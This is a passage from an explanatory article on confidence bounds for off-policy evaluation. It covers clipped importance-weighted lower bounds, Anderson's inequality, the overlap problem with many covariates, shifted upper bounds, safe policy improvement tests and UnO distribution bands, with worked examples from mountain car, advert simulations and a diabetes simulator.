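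Developers mostly respond by dropping the exact ratio. One common method uses each token's own ratio and ignores the rest of the product. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) uses this method and explains that the token ratio adjusts for how likely the new model is to choose that token after the text so far, but not for how likely it was to write that text. The remaining error grows with the difference between the models summed over the whole sequence.

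Other methods keep some information about the sequence. Shen and colleagues review one that takes the T-th root of the full ratio, so that length no longer inflates it, but this adds bias. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) replaces the product of earlier ratios with the smallest of them, which also adds bias. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps the product up to each token but clips it with limits that widen along the sequence, because the logarithm of the product naturally grows as √t after t tokens.

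These methods can work well for training, where a biased update may still improve the model. Shen and colleagues' method smoothly shrinks the influence of extreme ratios, and it remained stable when they split each batch of generated text into 64 successive updates. But stable training is little evidence that an interval covers V. An interval built from altered ratios needs a separate argument about the bias, and most training methods don't come with one.

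*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) simulates off-policy evaluation on sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. It uses exact importance ratios, so errors in the logged probabilities don't affect the results. For medium and large differences between the policies, its measure of how well the log covers the new policy fell from above 0.8 at 25 tokens to below 0.01 at 400. The typical error of the weighted estimate rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5, although the outcomes depended only on the first token. For small differences, coverage stayed above 0.7.

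According to the paper, even an average divergence of about 0.03 per token leaves negligible coverage at typical response lengths. At 400 tokens, the total divergence is L = 12, and e^12 is about 163,000 sequences. That number is large but still far below the worst-case limit, which depends on the least likely token the new model might choose at every position.

### Many covariates

A single decision can have a similar problem if it depends on many facts about a person. In observational studies, where treatment is not randomised, researchers usually assume that treatment is as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics, or covariates. They also assume overlap, which means that people with any given covariates could have been treated or untreated. Strict overlap requires the probabilities of being treated and untreated to both exceed some fixed ε > 0, whatever the covariates.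 This is the bounded-ratio condition for comparing a policy of treating everyone with one of treating no one.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* that recording more covariates makes the assumption of no unmeasured confounding more plausible but the overlap assumption less plausible. The extra covariates make treatment easier to predict, which pushes some treatment probabilities towards 0 or 1.

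Their main theorem shows how demanding strict overlap becomes when there are many covariates. By Bayes' theorem, a floor of ε on the treatment probabilities limits how much more common any combination of covariates can be in one group than in the other. If half of the people receive treatment and ε = 0.1, no combination can be more than nine times as common. The main theorem uses this to limit the distance between the two groups' average covariates, and that limit does not grow just because there are more covariates.

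For k uncorrelated covariates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within the groups, the average difference between the groups is at most 2.67/√k when ε = 0.1. That is 0.27 standard deviations with 100 covariates and 0.027 with 10,000, so the groups must be almost identical on most measurements. Lowering the floor to ε = 0.01 raises the limit for 100 covariates to 0.98. Strong correlations also weaken the result, because 100 versions of nearly the same measurement are equivalent to only a few uncorrelated ones.

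Strict overlap also has two consequences that don't depend on averages. No classifier can predict who received treatment with accuracy above 1 − ε. The total information that the covariates carry about treatment also has a fixed limit, so the average amount each one adds must shrink towards zero as their number grows. Even with a single covariate that is normally distributed in both groups, strict overlap is possible only if the two distributions are identical.

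Researchers can't always avoid the assumption by choosing another estimator. D'Amour and colleagues cite a result that a broad class of estimators needs strict overlap to guarantee errors that shrink as 1/√n across all possible relationships between covariates and outcomes. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that many analyses need strict overlap and calls it a strong requirement when there are many covariates.

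For trajectories, the corresponding information limit is that L, the sum of the average divergences at each step, can't exceed the logarithm of b. Keeping b at 50 over 32,000 tokens would therefore limit the average divergence to 0.00012 per token, about 250 times less than the 0.03 in *Causal Judge Evaluation*.

Strict overlap is easier to satisfy when treatment depends on only a few covariates or a simple summary of them. An A/B test that treats everyone with probability 0.5 satisfies it no matter how many covariates the analyst records. Randomisation helps less over long trajectories, because even a coin flip at each of T steps allows importance ratios of up to 2^T.

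## How does clipping give a valid lower bound without a limit on the ratios?

The limit b appears in Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein inequality because a few enormous values can pull the sample average far above the true mean. For a lower bound, shrinking the enormous values before averaging avoids this problem. Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues shows that the resulting bound is valid at every sample size, with no limit on the importance ratio ρ.

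The analyst needs to look at the individual values, because their average alone gives little information about the true mean. Suppose a variable is nearly always 0 but takes a huge value M so rarely that 95% of logs don't contain it. In the other 5% of logs, the sample average is at least M/n, although the true mean is only about 0.051 × M/n. A lower bound that depends only on the average and fails in at most 5% of logs can therefore be at most about one-twentieth of the average.

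*Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (Phan and Learned-Miller, 2026) uses an existing inequality to show that this is the worst case for sample sizes from 5 to 10,000. The average multiplied by n(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n)) is the best valid lower bound that depends only on the average and never falls as the average rises. At δ = 0.05, the multiplier is about 0.051 whatever the sample size. In the running example, an average of 0.5 would give a lower bound of 0.026 from either 500 or 10,000 decisions.

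### The two steps

Write X for the importance-weighted return ρG of one trajectory, and Y = min(X, c) for its clipped version. The argument has two steps:

1. Clipping never raises a value, so the mean of Y is at most the mean of X, which is at most V.
2. Y always lies between 0 and c, so a concentration inequality for bounded variables applies to it, with c in place of b.

A valid lower bound on the mean of Y is therefore a valid lower bound on V. Using the empirical Bernstein inequality for the second step gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

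V ≥ average of Y − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where s² is now the sample variance of the clipped values.

This is the earlier formula with c in place of b. The two policies determine b, but the analyst chooses c and must do so without looking at the values it will clip, for example by using a separate part of the log. The argument doesn't work for upper bounds, because the mean of Y can be below V.

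The table shows the bounds for the running example at different clipping thresholds. It uses δ = 0.05 and the true mean and variance of the clipped values, so bounds from an actual log would vary around these figures.

| Threshold c | Mean of the clipped values | Lower bound, n = 500 | Lower bound, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.108 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.18 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.5 | −0.90 | 0.34 |

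No value exceeds 50, so the last row is ordinary empirical Bernstein without clipping. With 500 decisions, its final term alone is 0.86, which is more than the value of π, 0.5. Clipping at 1 reduces that term to 0.017 and gives a positive bound. But most of the value of π comes from successful Bs, and clipping at 1 makes each of them count as 1 instead of 50. The bound then can't converge to anything above 0.108, however much data the analyst collects. The value of β is 0.206, so a bound with this threshold would almost never justify replacing β with π. The unclipped bound with 10,000 decisions is 0.34, which is high enough to justify the change.

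Clipping was optional in this example because b was only 50. In the earlier clinic example, the ratio for drug B is 1/x for a patient of severity x, so it has no upper limit and its variance is infinite. Suppose that drug B always works and the alternative never does, so that V = 0.5. Clipping the ratios at c lowers the mean to 0.5 − 1/(4c) and makes the variance finite. With c = 20 and 10,000 patients, the lower bound is about 0.44. Neither Hoeffding's inequality nor empirical Bernstein without clipping can give a bound here, because both require a finite b.

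### Separate thresholds, and the proof

The full theorem allows a different threshold cᵢ for each trajectory. This is useful when the log comes from several behaviour policies, since some may produce much larger ratios than others. Let Zᵢ = Yᵢ/cᵢ be the clipped value as a fraction of its threshold, and let H be the harmonic mean of the thresholds, n / Σ(1/cᵢ). With probability at least 1 − δ,

V ≥ H × [ average of Z − √( 2s_Z² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) ],

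where s_Z² is the sample variance of the fractions. When every threshold equals c, this becomes the simpler formula above.

The proof is short:

1. Each Zᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and the Zᵢ are independent because the trajectories are independent and the thresholds are fixed.
2. The empirical Bernstein inequality therefore applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expression in square brackets is at most the true mean of the average of Z.
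3. The mean of Yᵢ is at most V, so the mean of Zᵢ is at most V/cᵢ. Averaging over i, the true mean of the average of Z is at most V/H.
4. Combining lines 2 and 3 and multiplying by H gives the theorem.

Line 2 relies on a result from Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, which holds for independent variables even when their distributions differ. They start from Bennett's inequality, which uses the true variance and has a small final term of ln(1/δ)/(3n). Since the analyst doesn't know the true variance, they add a second inequality that limits how far the true standard deviation is likely to exceed the sample one. They allot half of the failure rate to each inequality, which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(2/δ). Substituting the second inequality into the first adds about 2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1). Adding this 2 to the 1/3 from Bennett's inequality gives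 the factor of 7/3, so about six sevenths of the final term comes from estimating the variance.

Separate thresholds prevent one value with a large range from making the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound large. In Thomas's example from the previous section, one value could reach 100 and the other 99 couldn't exceed 0.1, and the last term was about 8.7. If each threshold matches its value's limit, the harmonic mean of the thresholds is about 0.101 and the last term is about 0.009.

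The formula gives each trajectory a weight proportional to 1/cᵢ, so the value that could reach 100 counts a thousandth as much as each of the others. This reweighting is safe here because the mean of ρG is V, or less than V if support is missing, whichever behaviour policy produced the trajectory. In general it would be a mistake, because when variables have different means, we can learn little about their ordinary average from a bound on their reweighted average. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues use a single threshold for simplicity.

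### Which assumptions does the proof use?

The theorem is stated for "bounded random variables", but its proof never uses an upper bound on X. The proof requires the values to be independent and non-negative, the thresholds to be fixed, and the mean of X to be at most V. It doesn't require a positive lower bound on β's probabilities or a finite variance for ρ.

The clipped lower bound doesn't need the support condition either, since missing support can only lower the mean of ρG. If β never plays B in the running example, the bound approaches 0.1 at best, which is valid but far below the true value of 0.5. The analyst would wrongly conclude that there is no evidence in favour of π, but wouldn't overestimate its value.

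The values must be non-negative, because clipping limits only large positive values and would leave negative ones without a lower limit. Ordinary per-decision importance sampling can produce negative values once returns have been rescaled, so Thomas's dissertation derives a normalised version that stays at or above zero and uses that with the theorem instead.

### Clip the product or the ratio?

An analyst could clip the importance ratio before multiplying by the return, using min(ρ, c)G in place of min(ρG, c). This is also valid for a lower bound, since min(ρ, c)G lies between 0 and c and never exceeds ρG. But it removes more than necessary. Because G is at most 1,

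min(ρ, c)G = min(ρG, cG) ≤ min(ρG, c).

A third option is to set ratios above c to zero. Thomas describes a method of this kind that Léon Bottou and colleagues developed independently for advertising. Thomas calls this method "clipping" and uses "collapsing" for replacing ratios above c with c. The table compares the three options for two trajectories, both with ρ = 50 and c = 10.

| Value used in the average | G = 1 | G = 0.1 |
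|---|---|---|
| ρG, unmodified | 50 | 5 |
| min(ρG, c) | 10 | 5 |
| min(ρ, c)G | 10 | 1 |
| ρG, with ratios above c set to zero | 0 | 0 |

Clipping the product doesn't change the second trajectory's contribution, because its large ratio multiplies a small return and the product is too small to distort the average. When returns are either 0 or 1, as in the running example, clipping the product and clipping the ratio give the same result. They differ most when typical returns are small but not zero.

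The inequality guarantees that clipping the product gives a mean at least as high, but the lower bound may not be higher. Clipping the product also keeps larger values, which can increase the sample variance, and the bound subtracts a term that grows with that variance.

Bottou and colleagues' method also sets the threshold to the fifth-largest ratio in the log and then treats it as if it had been fixed in advance, so the resulting interval is only approximate. In Thomas's gridworld experiments, its lower bounds were still below those of the exact method when both used ordinary importance sampling. Thomas suspects that the exact method's better choice of threshold was responsible, but notes that the different treatment of large values could also explain the gap.

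### Anderson's inequality

An inequality that Anderson published in 1969 avoids b without clipping, by using the whole distribution of the sample instead of just its mean and variance.

Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, describe the idea as drawing an envelope around the observed distribution. For any value x, the fraction of the sample at or below x is an estimate of the true probability of a value at or below x. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these estimates are simultaneously within

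w = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the truth. The lower bound is the smallest mean of any non-negative distribution that fits inside the envelope.

That distribution is the sample with the top fraction w of its values changed to zero. Its mean is Anderson's lower bound. The only fact about the range that the bound uses is that values can't be below zero, so the largest possible value doesn't affect it.

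In the running example with n = 500, w is about 0.061. Setting the top 6.1% of the sample to zero removes all the successful Bs, which make up 0.8% of the sample on average, and some of the successful As. This leaves a bound of about 0.07, slightly better than the 0.06 from clipping at 1. With n = 10,000, w is about 0.014, so the successful Bs still contribute nothing. The bound is about 0.10, compared with 0.34 from empirical Bernstein with c = 50. The successful Bs start to contribute only when w falls below 0.008, which requires about 29,000 decisions.

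Anderson's inequality also requires all the values to have the same distribution, so the log must come from a single behaviour policy. Phan and colleagues develop a bound that is never worse than Anderson's and often much better when both ends of the range are known. When only one end is known, as with unlimited importance ratios, their bound equals Anderson's.

### The mountain-car test

Thomas and colleagues compared the methods on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. They used 100,000 trajectories of at most 20 steps, generated by a suboptimal policy. The evaluation policy was an adjusted version of that policy. The average of ρG was 0.191, and the largest value was about 316.

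| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Clipping (Theorem 1) | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The last two bounds are so low because the theoretical limit on ρG is so large. The researchers searched for the largest ratio possible at any one step, which was a little under 3, and assumed that it could occur at all 20 steps and end in a return of 1. They report the resulting limit as 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion. Either bound implies a limit of about 1.5 billion, so the printed exponent seems slightly too high. Both values are millions of times larger than anything in the log.

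The best threshold c was around 100. With c = 100, the final term of the clipped bound is about 0.01, compared with about 130,000 for the unclipped empirical Bernstein bound.

Anderson's bound is positive but leaves out most of the sample average. For 100,000 trajectories, w is about 0.0043, so the method sets the largest 429 or so values to 0. The difference between 0.191 and 0.055 implies that these values supplied about 71% of the sample average. Clipping at 100 keeps most of their contribution, because it reduces only the values above 100, and reduces them to 100 rather than 0.

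The dissertation found a similar ranking on several pairs of gridworld policies, using up to 10,000 trajectories. Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein never produced a lower bound above zero. Clipping nearly always gave the highest exact bound, although Anderson's was sometimes higher with few trajectories. To handle both situations, Thomas suggests computing each bound with a failure rate of δ/2 and using the higher one. The exact bounds almost never exceeded the true value, even though δ allowed this 5% of the time.

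### Adverts, with more data

Clipping can need a lot of data in a harder problem, such as the advert simulation described at the start. Most trajectories there contain no clicks, so most weighted returns are zero. Thomas and colleagues used clipping to get the lower bound of 0.077 from 2 million trajectories. Anderson's inequality and empirical Bernstein gave clearly worse bounds at the same sample sizes. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million trajectories.

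That bound exceeded the old policy's value by only 0.0005. In a related experiment with ten repetitions at each sample size, the largest standard deviation among the bounds was 0.002. With another log of 2 million trajectories, the bound might therefore not have exceeded the old policy's value.

After collecting 5 million trajectories from the old policy, the researchers ran the new one and collected another million. They combined the data from both policies to calculate the final lower bound, which the theorem permits because it doesn't require the data to be identically distributed. The caption gives this bound as 0.81, evidently a misprint for 0.081, since the new policy's true value was about 0.086.

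Thomas later got a stronger result from much less data, using a simulator based on a different company's website. Trajectories had 10 steps instead of 20, and the analysis used the normalised per-decision estimator. The log contained 100,000 trajectories, 90% from the current policy and 10% from a policy that chose between two classes of advert at random. The current policy had a click rate of 0.432%. The new policy had a 95% lower bound of 0.447% and a true rate of about 0.496%.

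### From a bound to a decision

A company with an existing policy may mainly want to know whether the new policy is better. The analyst can set the lower bound equal to the old policy's value and solve for δ. The formula is a quadratic equation in √ln(2/δ), so this takes no extra data and little computation. In the running example with c = 50, a log of 10,000 decisions with typical averages would give 99.98% confidence that π is better than β, while a typical log of 500 would give no confidence.

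Thomas plots this confidence for every possible baseline, so a manager can see the evidence for a large improvement, a small one or a decline. Each point on the curve is valid on its own, but the stated confidence doesn't apply to all the points at once.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turn the lower bound into an automatic test for deployment. The user chooses a baseline value and a failure rate δ. The algorithm then works as follows:

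1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to search for a policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower bound on the value of that one policy.
4. Return the policy if the bound is at least as high as the baseline. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The split is necessary because searching and testing on the same data would favour policies that happen to look good in that log. If an algorithm tests two policies and returns either one that passes, it can return a bad policy with probability as high as 2δ, and searching through thousands of policies could make the error rate much worse. With the split, the algorithm tests only one policy, using data that was not used to choose it, so it returns a policy below the baseline with probability at most δ.

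This guarantee limits the probability that a run returns a policy worse than the baseline to 5%, which doesn't mean that a returned policy has a 95% chance of beating the baseline. In Thomas's example, the baseline is so high that no policy can reach it. An algorithm that returned a policy in 5% of runs and nothing in the rest would satisfy the guarantee, even though every policy it returned would be worse than the baseline. The guarantee also holds even if the algorithm never finds an improvement. For this reason, Thomas dropped the name "high confidence policy improvement" in the dissertation and called the method "safe policy improvement".

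On mountain car with δ = 0.05, the version of the algorithm that used the clipped bound never changed the policy with 50 trajectories, but found improvements with 900. A more careful search that guarded against overfitting found them with 400. With 5,000 trajectories, it moved directly to an optimal policy.

Thomas and colleagues also ran the algorithm repeatedly, collecting new data with each improved policy. They tested versions using the clipped bound and two approximate alternatives, a t-test and a bootstrap. Each version wrongly approved policies in fewer than 0.6% of cases on mountain car and never did so in the gridworld or advert experiments. The runs reused old test data, which could influence the choice of later candidates, so the strict guarantee applied only until the first change of policy. They accepted this because reusing the data made the test sets much larger, and they expected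 the clipped bound to be conservative enough to outweigh the small bias.

The same structure appears in later work on Seldonian algorithms, a family of methods that let users limit the probability of unwanted behaviour. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the 2015 work on policy improvement as the starting point for these algorithms. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the approach to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train a candidate model on part of the data and use held-out prompts to test whether its responses are too harmful on average, according to a learned scoring model.

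Their test uses no importance ratios because the candidate itself generates the responses, so it needs neither the support condition nor clipping, and the researchers use an ordinary t-test. They can run the candidate directly because generating text for a scoring model harms no one.

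## How is a valid upper bound obtained, and with it a full interval?

Clipping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the clipped mean is also a valid lower bound on the true value V, but an upper bound on the clipped mean can fall below V. In the running example, clipping the importance-weighted return ρG at c = 10 lowers its mean from V = 0.5 to 0.18. With 10,000 logged decisions, a 95% upper bound on the clipped mean would typically be about 0.21, far below V, and more data would bring it closer to 0.18.

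Without clipping, the analyst again needs a limit b on ρG. In their 2021 paper on off-policy variance, Chandak and colleagues avoid this requirement by using the known maximum of the returns and the known mean of the importance ratio ρ. The clipped lower bound needs neither fact.

### Why non-negative values are not enough

A log can easily miss a rare, very large value that accounts for much of the mean. If the analyst knows only that a variable is never negative and has a finite mean, there is no limit on how much such a value could add to the mean.

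This defeats any upper bound, whatever the data:

1. Take any distribution F and any number K, however large.
2. Mix F with a rare value. Make its probability so small that a log of n values almost never contains it, and make the value so large that the mean of the mixture exceeds K.
3. A valid upper bound must exceed K in at least a fraction 1 − δ of logs from the mixture.
4. Almost all of these logs are indistinguishable from logs of F. The bound must therefore exceed K in almost the same fraction of logs from F.

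Since K can be any number and the probability of the rare value can be as small as we like, the bound must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) states this result for non-negative variables and derives it from a much older theorem.

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that if an interval contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution in a broad class, it must also contain every other number with at least that probability. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, restates the theorem and shows that it also covers analysts who decide when to stop sampling as the data come in, so collecting data until the log looks reassuring doesn't help.

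The original theorem assumes that the mean could be any real number. Lower bounds then fail for the same reason as upper bounds, because the log might be missing a huge negative value. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a modern version in which every valid interval has infinite expected length. Non-negative variables have no negative values, so the obstacle applies only to upper bounds, and the clipped lower bound can exist.

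The usual solution is to assume more than non-negativity. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) notes that Hoeffding's inequality, empirical Bernstein and similar bounds all need a further assumption, such as a known maximum or a limit on the variance. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) points out that the analyst must know the variance limit in advance, because finite variance alone is not enough.

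For importance-weighted returns, the analyst already has the extra information, because the return G is at most 1 and the mean of ρ under β is exactly 1 when support holds. A trajectory with a ratio of 100 million and a probability of one in a million would by itself give ρ a mean of at least 100, which is impossible. The trajectories missing from the log can therefore add at most 1 to V in total, and less if logged trajectories with low returns already account for part of the mean of ρ.

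### Shifting the returns

Theorem 5 of the variance paper turns this into a method. Choose a constant ξ before looking at the data and subtract it from every return. Then

mean of ρ(G − ξ) = mean of ρG − ξ × mean of ρ = V − ξ.

The second equality holds because the mean of ρ is 1. Adding ξ to an upper bound on the mean of ρ(G − ξ) therefore gives an upper bound on V, and the same is true of lower bounds. The term ξρ is a control variate, a quantity with a known mean that we subtract to change the shape of a distribution.

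Chandak and colleagues write the theorem as an equation between two confidence bounds, but the two bounds generally differ. In the running example, with 10,000 decisions, no clipping and an allowed failure rate of 0.025, the empirical Bernstein inequality typically gives an upper bound of about 0.68 with ξ = 0 and about 0.62 with ξ = 1. Both are valid. The shift tightens the bound here because B usually succeeds, so ξ = 1 turns most of the values of 50 into zeros.

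The theorem only shifts the variable, so the ratios still need a limit. With ξ = 1, the values in the running example lie between −50 and 0 instead of between 0 and 50. The range is just as wide, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin as before.

The limit disappears only when the analyst combines the shift with clipping. Setting ξ to the maximum return makes G − ξ zero or negative, so all extreme values of ρ(G − ξ) are negative. Clipping them raises the mean, which is safe for an upper bound. Chandak and colleagues write in the appendix to their UnO paper that Theorem 5 removes the limit, but this is shorthand for using the shift and clipping together.

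Clipping wouldn't work with an intermediate value of ξ. If ξ = 0.5, for example, ρ(G − ξ) can take large positive and large negative values. Clipping the negative values would keep an upper bound valid, but the positive values would still be unbounded.

### The upper bound

For returns between 0 and 1, the argument with ξ = 1 has four steps:

1. ρ(G − 1) is never positive, and its mean is V − 1.
2. Replacing every value below −c by −c can only raise the mean.
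3. The clipped values lie between −c and 0, so a concentration inequality gives an upper bound on their mean.
4. Adding 1 gives an upper bound on V.

It is simpler to reverse the signs. The quantity 1 − G is how far a return falls short of the maximum, and the mean of ρ(1 − G) is 1 − V. The upper bound on V is therefore 1 minus a lower bound on the mean of ρ(1 − G), and the clipped lower bound of Thomas and colleagues gives us that directly. Write W = min(ρ(1 − G), c). With probability at least 1 − δ,

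V ≤ 1 − average of W + √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where s² is the sample variance of W. In this form the bound stays valid even without full support, because it treats the missing trajectories as if they earned the maximum return.

To get a full interval, the analyst computes the lower bound from ρG and the upper bound from ρ(1 − G), each with a failure rate of δ/2. The two bounds can use different thresholds. Léon Bottou and colleagues had already used the known mean of the ratios to build a two-sided interval for advertising data.

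### The interval in the running example

The table clips both quantities at c = 10.

| Logged outcome | Probability under β | min(ρG, 10) | min(ρ(1 − G), 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, success | 0.198 | 0.505 | 0 |
| A, failure | 0.792 | 0 | 0.505 |
| B, success | 0.008 | 10 | 0 |
| B, failure | 0.002 | 0 | 10 |
| Mean | | 0.18 | 0.42 |

With unlimited data, the lower bound approaches 0.18 and the upper bound approaches 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. The interval [0.18, 0.58] contains the true value of 0.5, but more data won't narrow it further at this threshold. With δ = 0.05, a typical interval runs from 0.14 to 0.60 for 10,000 decisions and from 0 to 0.85 for 500.

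The upper end is much closer to the true value because B usually succeeds. Four fifths of the outcomes with a ratio of 50 are successes, and clipping affects successes only in the lower bound. If B usually failed, the lower end would be closer.

The clipped interval is also safer in the unlucky logs for which the textbook interval was narrow and wrong. Suppose a log of 100 decisions contains 20 successful As, 80 failed As and no Bs. With c = 1, the clipped interval runs from 0 to 0.76. It is wide because its lower end counts only logged successes and its upper end subtracts only logged failures, so with no Bs in the log it has to allow for B always failing or always succeeding.

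In the clinic example, the shift makes clipping unnecessary for the upper bound. If B always works and the alternative never does, every failure involves the alternative, whose ratio is never above 1. So ρ(1 − G) stays between 0 and 1, although the ratio for B has no upper limit. With 10,000 patients and an error probability of 0.05 for each bound, the upper bound is about 0.51. The earlier lower bound, with c = 20, was about 0.44.

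The method is less useful when typical returns are far below the maximum. In the advert simulation, ruling out the new policy would require an upper bound below 0.0765 clicks per trajectory. If a user could click all 20 adverts, the maximum return is 20 clicks, so 0.0765 clicks is about 0.004 when returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the mean of ρ(1 − G) would then have to exceed 0.996, so clipping and sampling error together could remove no more than 0.4% of the mean of ρ. A lower maximum would make this easier, but only if the analyst can be sure that no return exceeds it.

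### Weighting each reward separately

The shift also works with per-decision importance sampling. In Theorem 6, Chandak and colleagues subtract the largest possible reward, R_max, from the reward at each step. Ignoring discounting, the new variable is

Σ ρ_t (R_t − R_max), summed over the steps t,

where R_t is the reward at step t and ρ_t is the product of the ratios up to and including that step. Every term is zero or negative, so the analyst can clip large negative sums and get a valid upper bound. Each ρ_t has a mean of 1, so the subtraction lowers the mean by exactly the maximum return, which the analyst adds back at the end. For a lower bound, the analyst subtracts the smallest possible reward instead, so that every term is zero or positive.

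The last reward still gets the product of all the ratios, so extreme values remain possible and clipping is still necessary.

If a trajectory ends early, say after 3 of 20 steps, the analyst must fill in the other 17 steps with rewards of zero and keep the product of ratios fixed at its last value. Otherwise the method would subtract R_max only 3 times for that trajectory but add it back 20 times, making the upper bound higher than necessary.

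### From the mean to the variance

Chandak and colleagues developed these bounds to bound the variance of the return under π. A diabetes treatment that works well on average might still be dangerous if its results vary a lot from day to day. The sample variance of ρG doesn't measure the variance of the return, because it also includes variation in the importance ratios.

The variance of G is the mean of G² minus the square of the mean of G. Importance sampling can estimate both terms, because the mean of ρG² under β equals the mean of G² under π, and the same holds for G. Subtracting a lower bound on the squared mean from an upper bound on the mean of ρG² gives an upper bound on the variance. Theorems 5 and 6 also cover G², so clipping works for G² too. In the per-decision version, the weight for a product of two rewards includes the ratios up to the later of the two steps.

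Each of these bounds can fail, so their failure rates must add up to at most δ. For an upper bound on the variance, the published algorithm allots δ/2 to the mean of ρG² and δ/4 to each side of an interval for the mean return. It needs both sides because returns can be negative, so either end of the interval may give the smallest possible square. Bounding the variance both above and below requires dividing δ further.

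Bounding the two parts of the variance separately can lose a lot of information. Returns in the running example are 0 or 1, so G² = G, and both means have the interval [0.18, 0.58] when c = 10 and data are unlimited. The lower bound on the variance is then 0.18 − 0.58², which is negative, and the upper bound is 0.58 − 0.18², or about 0.55. Any return between 0 and 1 has a variance between 0 and 0.25, so these bounds add no information about the variance, even though the interval for the mean is informative.

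Chandak and colleagues tested the variance bounds on a diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a gridworld, with 100 trials each. The guaranteed intervals were conservative, and approximate bootstrap intervals were narrower. In the diabetes task, both policies drew actions from normal distributions with the same spread but different centres. The importance ratio therefore has no upper limit, as with the robot's steering corrections, so ordinary Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein bounds would not apply.

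### Bounding the whole distribution

UnO extends the method from the mean to the whole distribution of returns. Let F(x) be the probability that π's return is at most x. Write 1{G ≤ x} for an indicator, which equals 1 if the logged return is at most x and 0 otherwise. The importance sampling argument works for this indicator just as it does for the return:

F(x) = mean of ρ × 1{G ≤ x} under β.

The indicator lies between 0 and 1, so the analyst can bound F(x) in the same way as V. A clipped lower bound on the mean of ρ × 1{G ≤ x} is a lower bound on F(x). For the upper bound, the analyst computes a clipped lower bound on the mean of ρ × 1{G > x} and subtracts it from 1.

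When data come directly from π, a standard inequality bounds the whole distribution at once, and Anderson's inequality uses it. Chandak and colleagues explain that this doesn't carry over to logged data because each observation raises the estimated distribution by ρ/n instead of 1/n, these steps need not add up to 1, and the data may come from several behaviour policies. UnO therefore bounds F at a limited number of key points and extends those bounds to the points between them. Since F never decreases, a lower bound at one point also holds at every higher point, and an upper bound also holds at every lower point. Together, these bounds form a band that contains all of F with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the failure rates at the key points add up to at most δ.

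The analyst can then bound any property of the distribution by finding its smallest and largest values among all the distributions that fit inside the band:

- **Mean:** the lower bound comes from the upper edge of the band, which puts as much probability as possible on low returns. The upper bound comes from the lower edge.
- **Quantiles:** the same two edges give the lowest and highest possible median, or any other quantile.
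- **Tail risk:** conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Its bounds come from the same edges and depend mostly on the band at low returns.

All these bounds hold at the same time whenever the true distribution lies within the band, so an analyst can look at several properties and report any of them without further correction.

In the running example, returns are 0 or 1, so the only unknown is the probability of a 0. With c = 10 and unlimited data, the band puts this probability between 0.42 and 0.82, so the interval for the mean is still [0.18, 0.58]. The median could be 0 or 1. The average of the worst quarter of returns must be 0, and the average of the worst half lies between 0 and 0.16. The variance lies between about 0.15 and 0.25, a much narrower range than bounding its two parts separately would give.

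This example needs only one key point because the analyst knows that no other returns are possible. If returns could be anywhere between 0 and 1, the same bounds at a single key point of 0.5 would give a wider interval for the mean, [0.09, 0.79]. This is because returns at or below 0.5 might all be 0 or all be 0.5, and returns above it might all be just over 0.5 or all be 1.

More key points would narrow those gaps but leave a smaller failure rate for each point, which widens the margins. The margins grow slowly, because they depend on the failure rate only through its logarithm. Splitting δ = 0.05 equally between nine points makes the main term of the empirical Bernstein margin about 22% larger than with one point, and the final term about 50% larger. In their experiments, Chandak and colleagues used log(n) key points for n trajectories, or about nine for 10,000. They used 5% of the data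 to choose the positions and failure rates that minimised the area of the band, then computed the band from the other 95%. A poor choice makes the band wider but doesn't affect its validity.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, independently developed a similar estimator for single decisions. They proved that the largest error in the estimated distribution shrinks as 1/√n, and calculated how much that error can affect various measures of risk. For returns between 0 and 1, an error of at most 0.01 in the distribution means an error of at most 0.01 in the mean, 0.03 in the variance and 0.2 in the average of the worst 5%. Their analysis excludes quantiles, which can jump after a tiny change in the distribution. UnO can still bound a quantile, but the bounds may be far apart, as they are for the median in the running example. Huang and colleagues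 also give a version that uses a model of the rewards to reduce the variance of the estimate.

### How well did UnO do in simulations?

Chandak and colleagues tested UnO on three simulated tasks:

- A diabetes simulator in which the policy sets two parameters of the formula for insulin doses.
- A recommender system that chooses between a fixed set of items.
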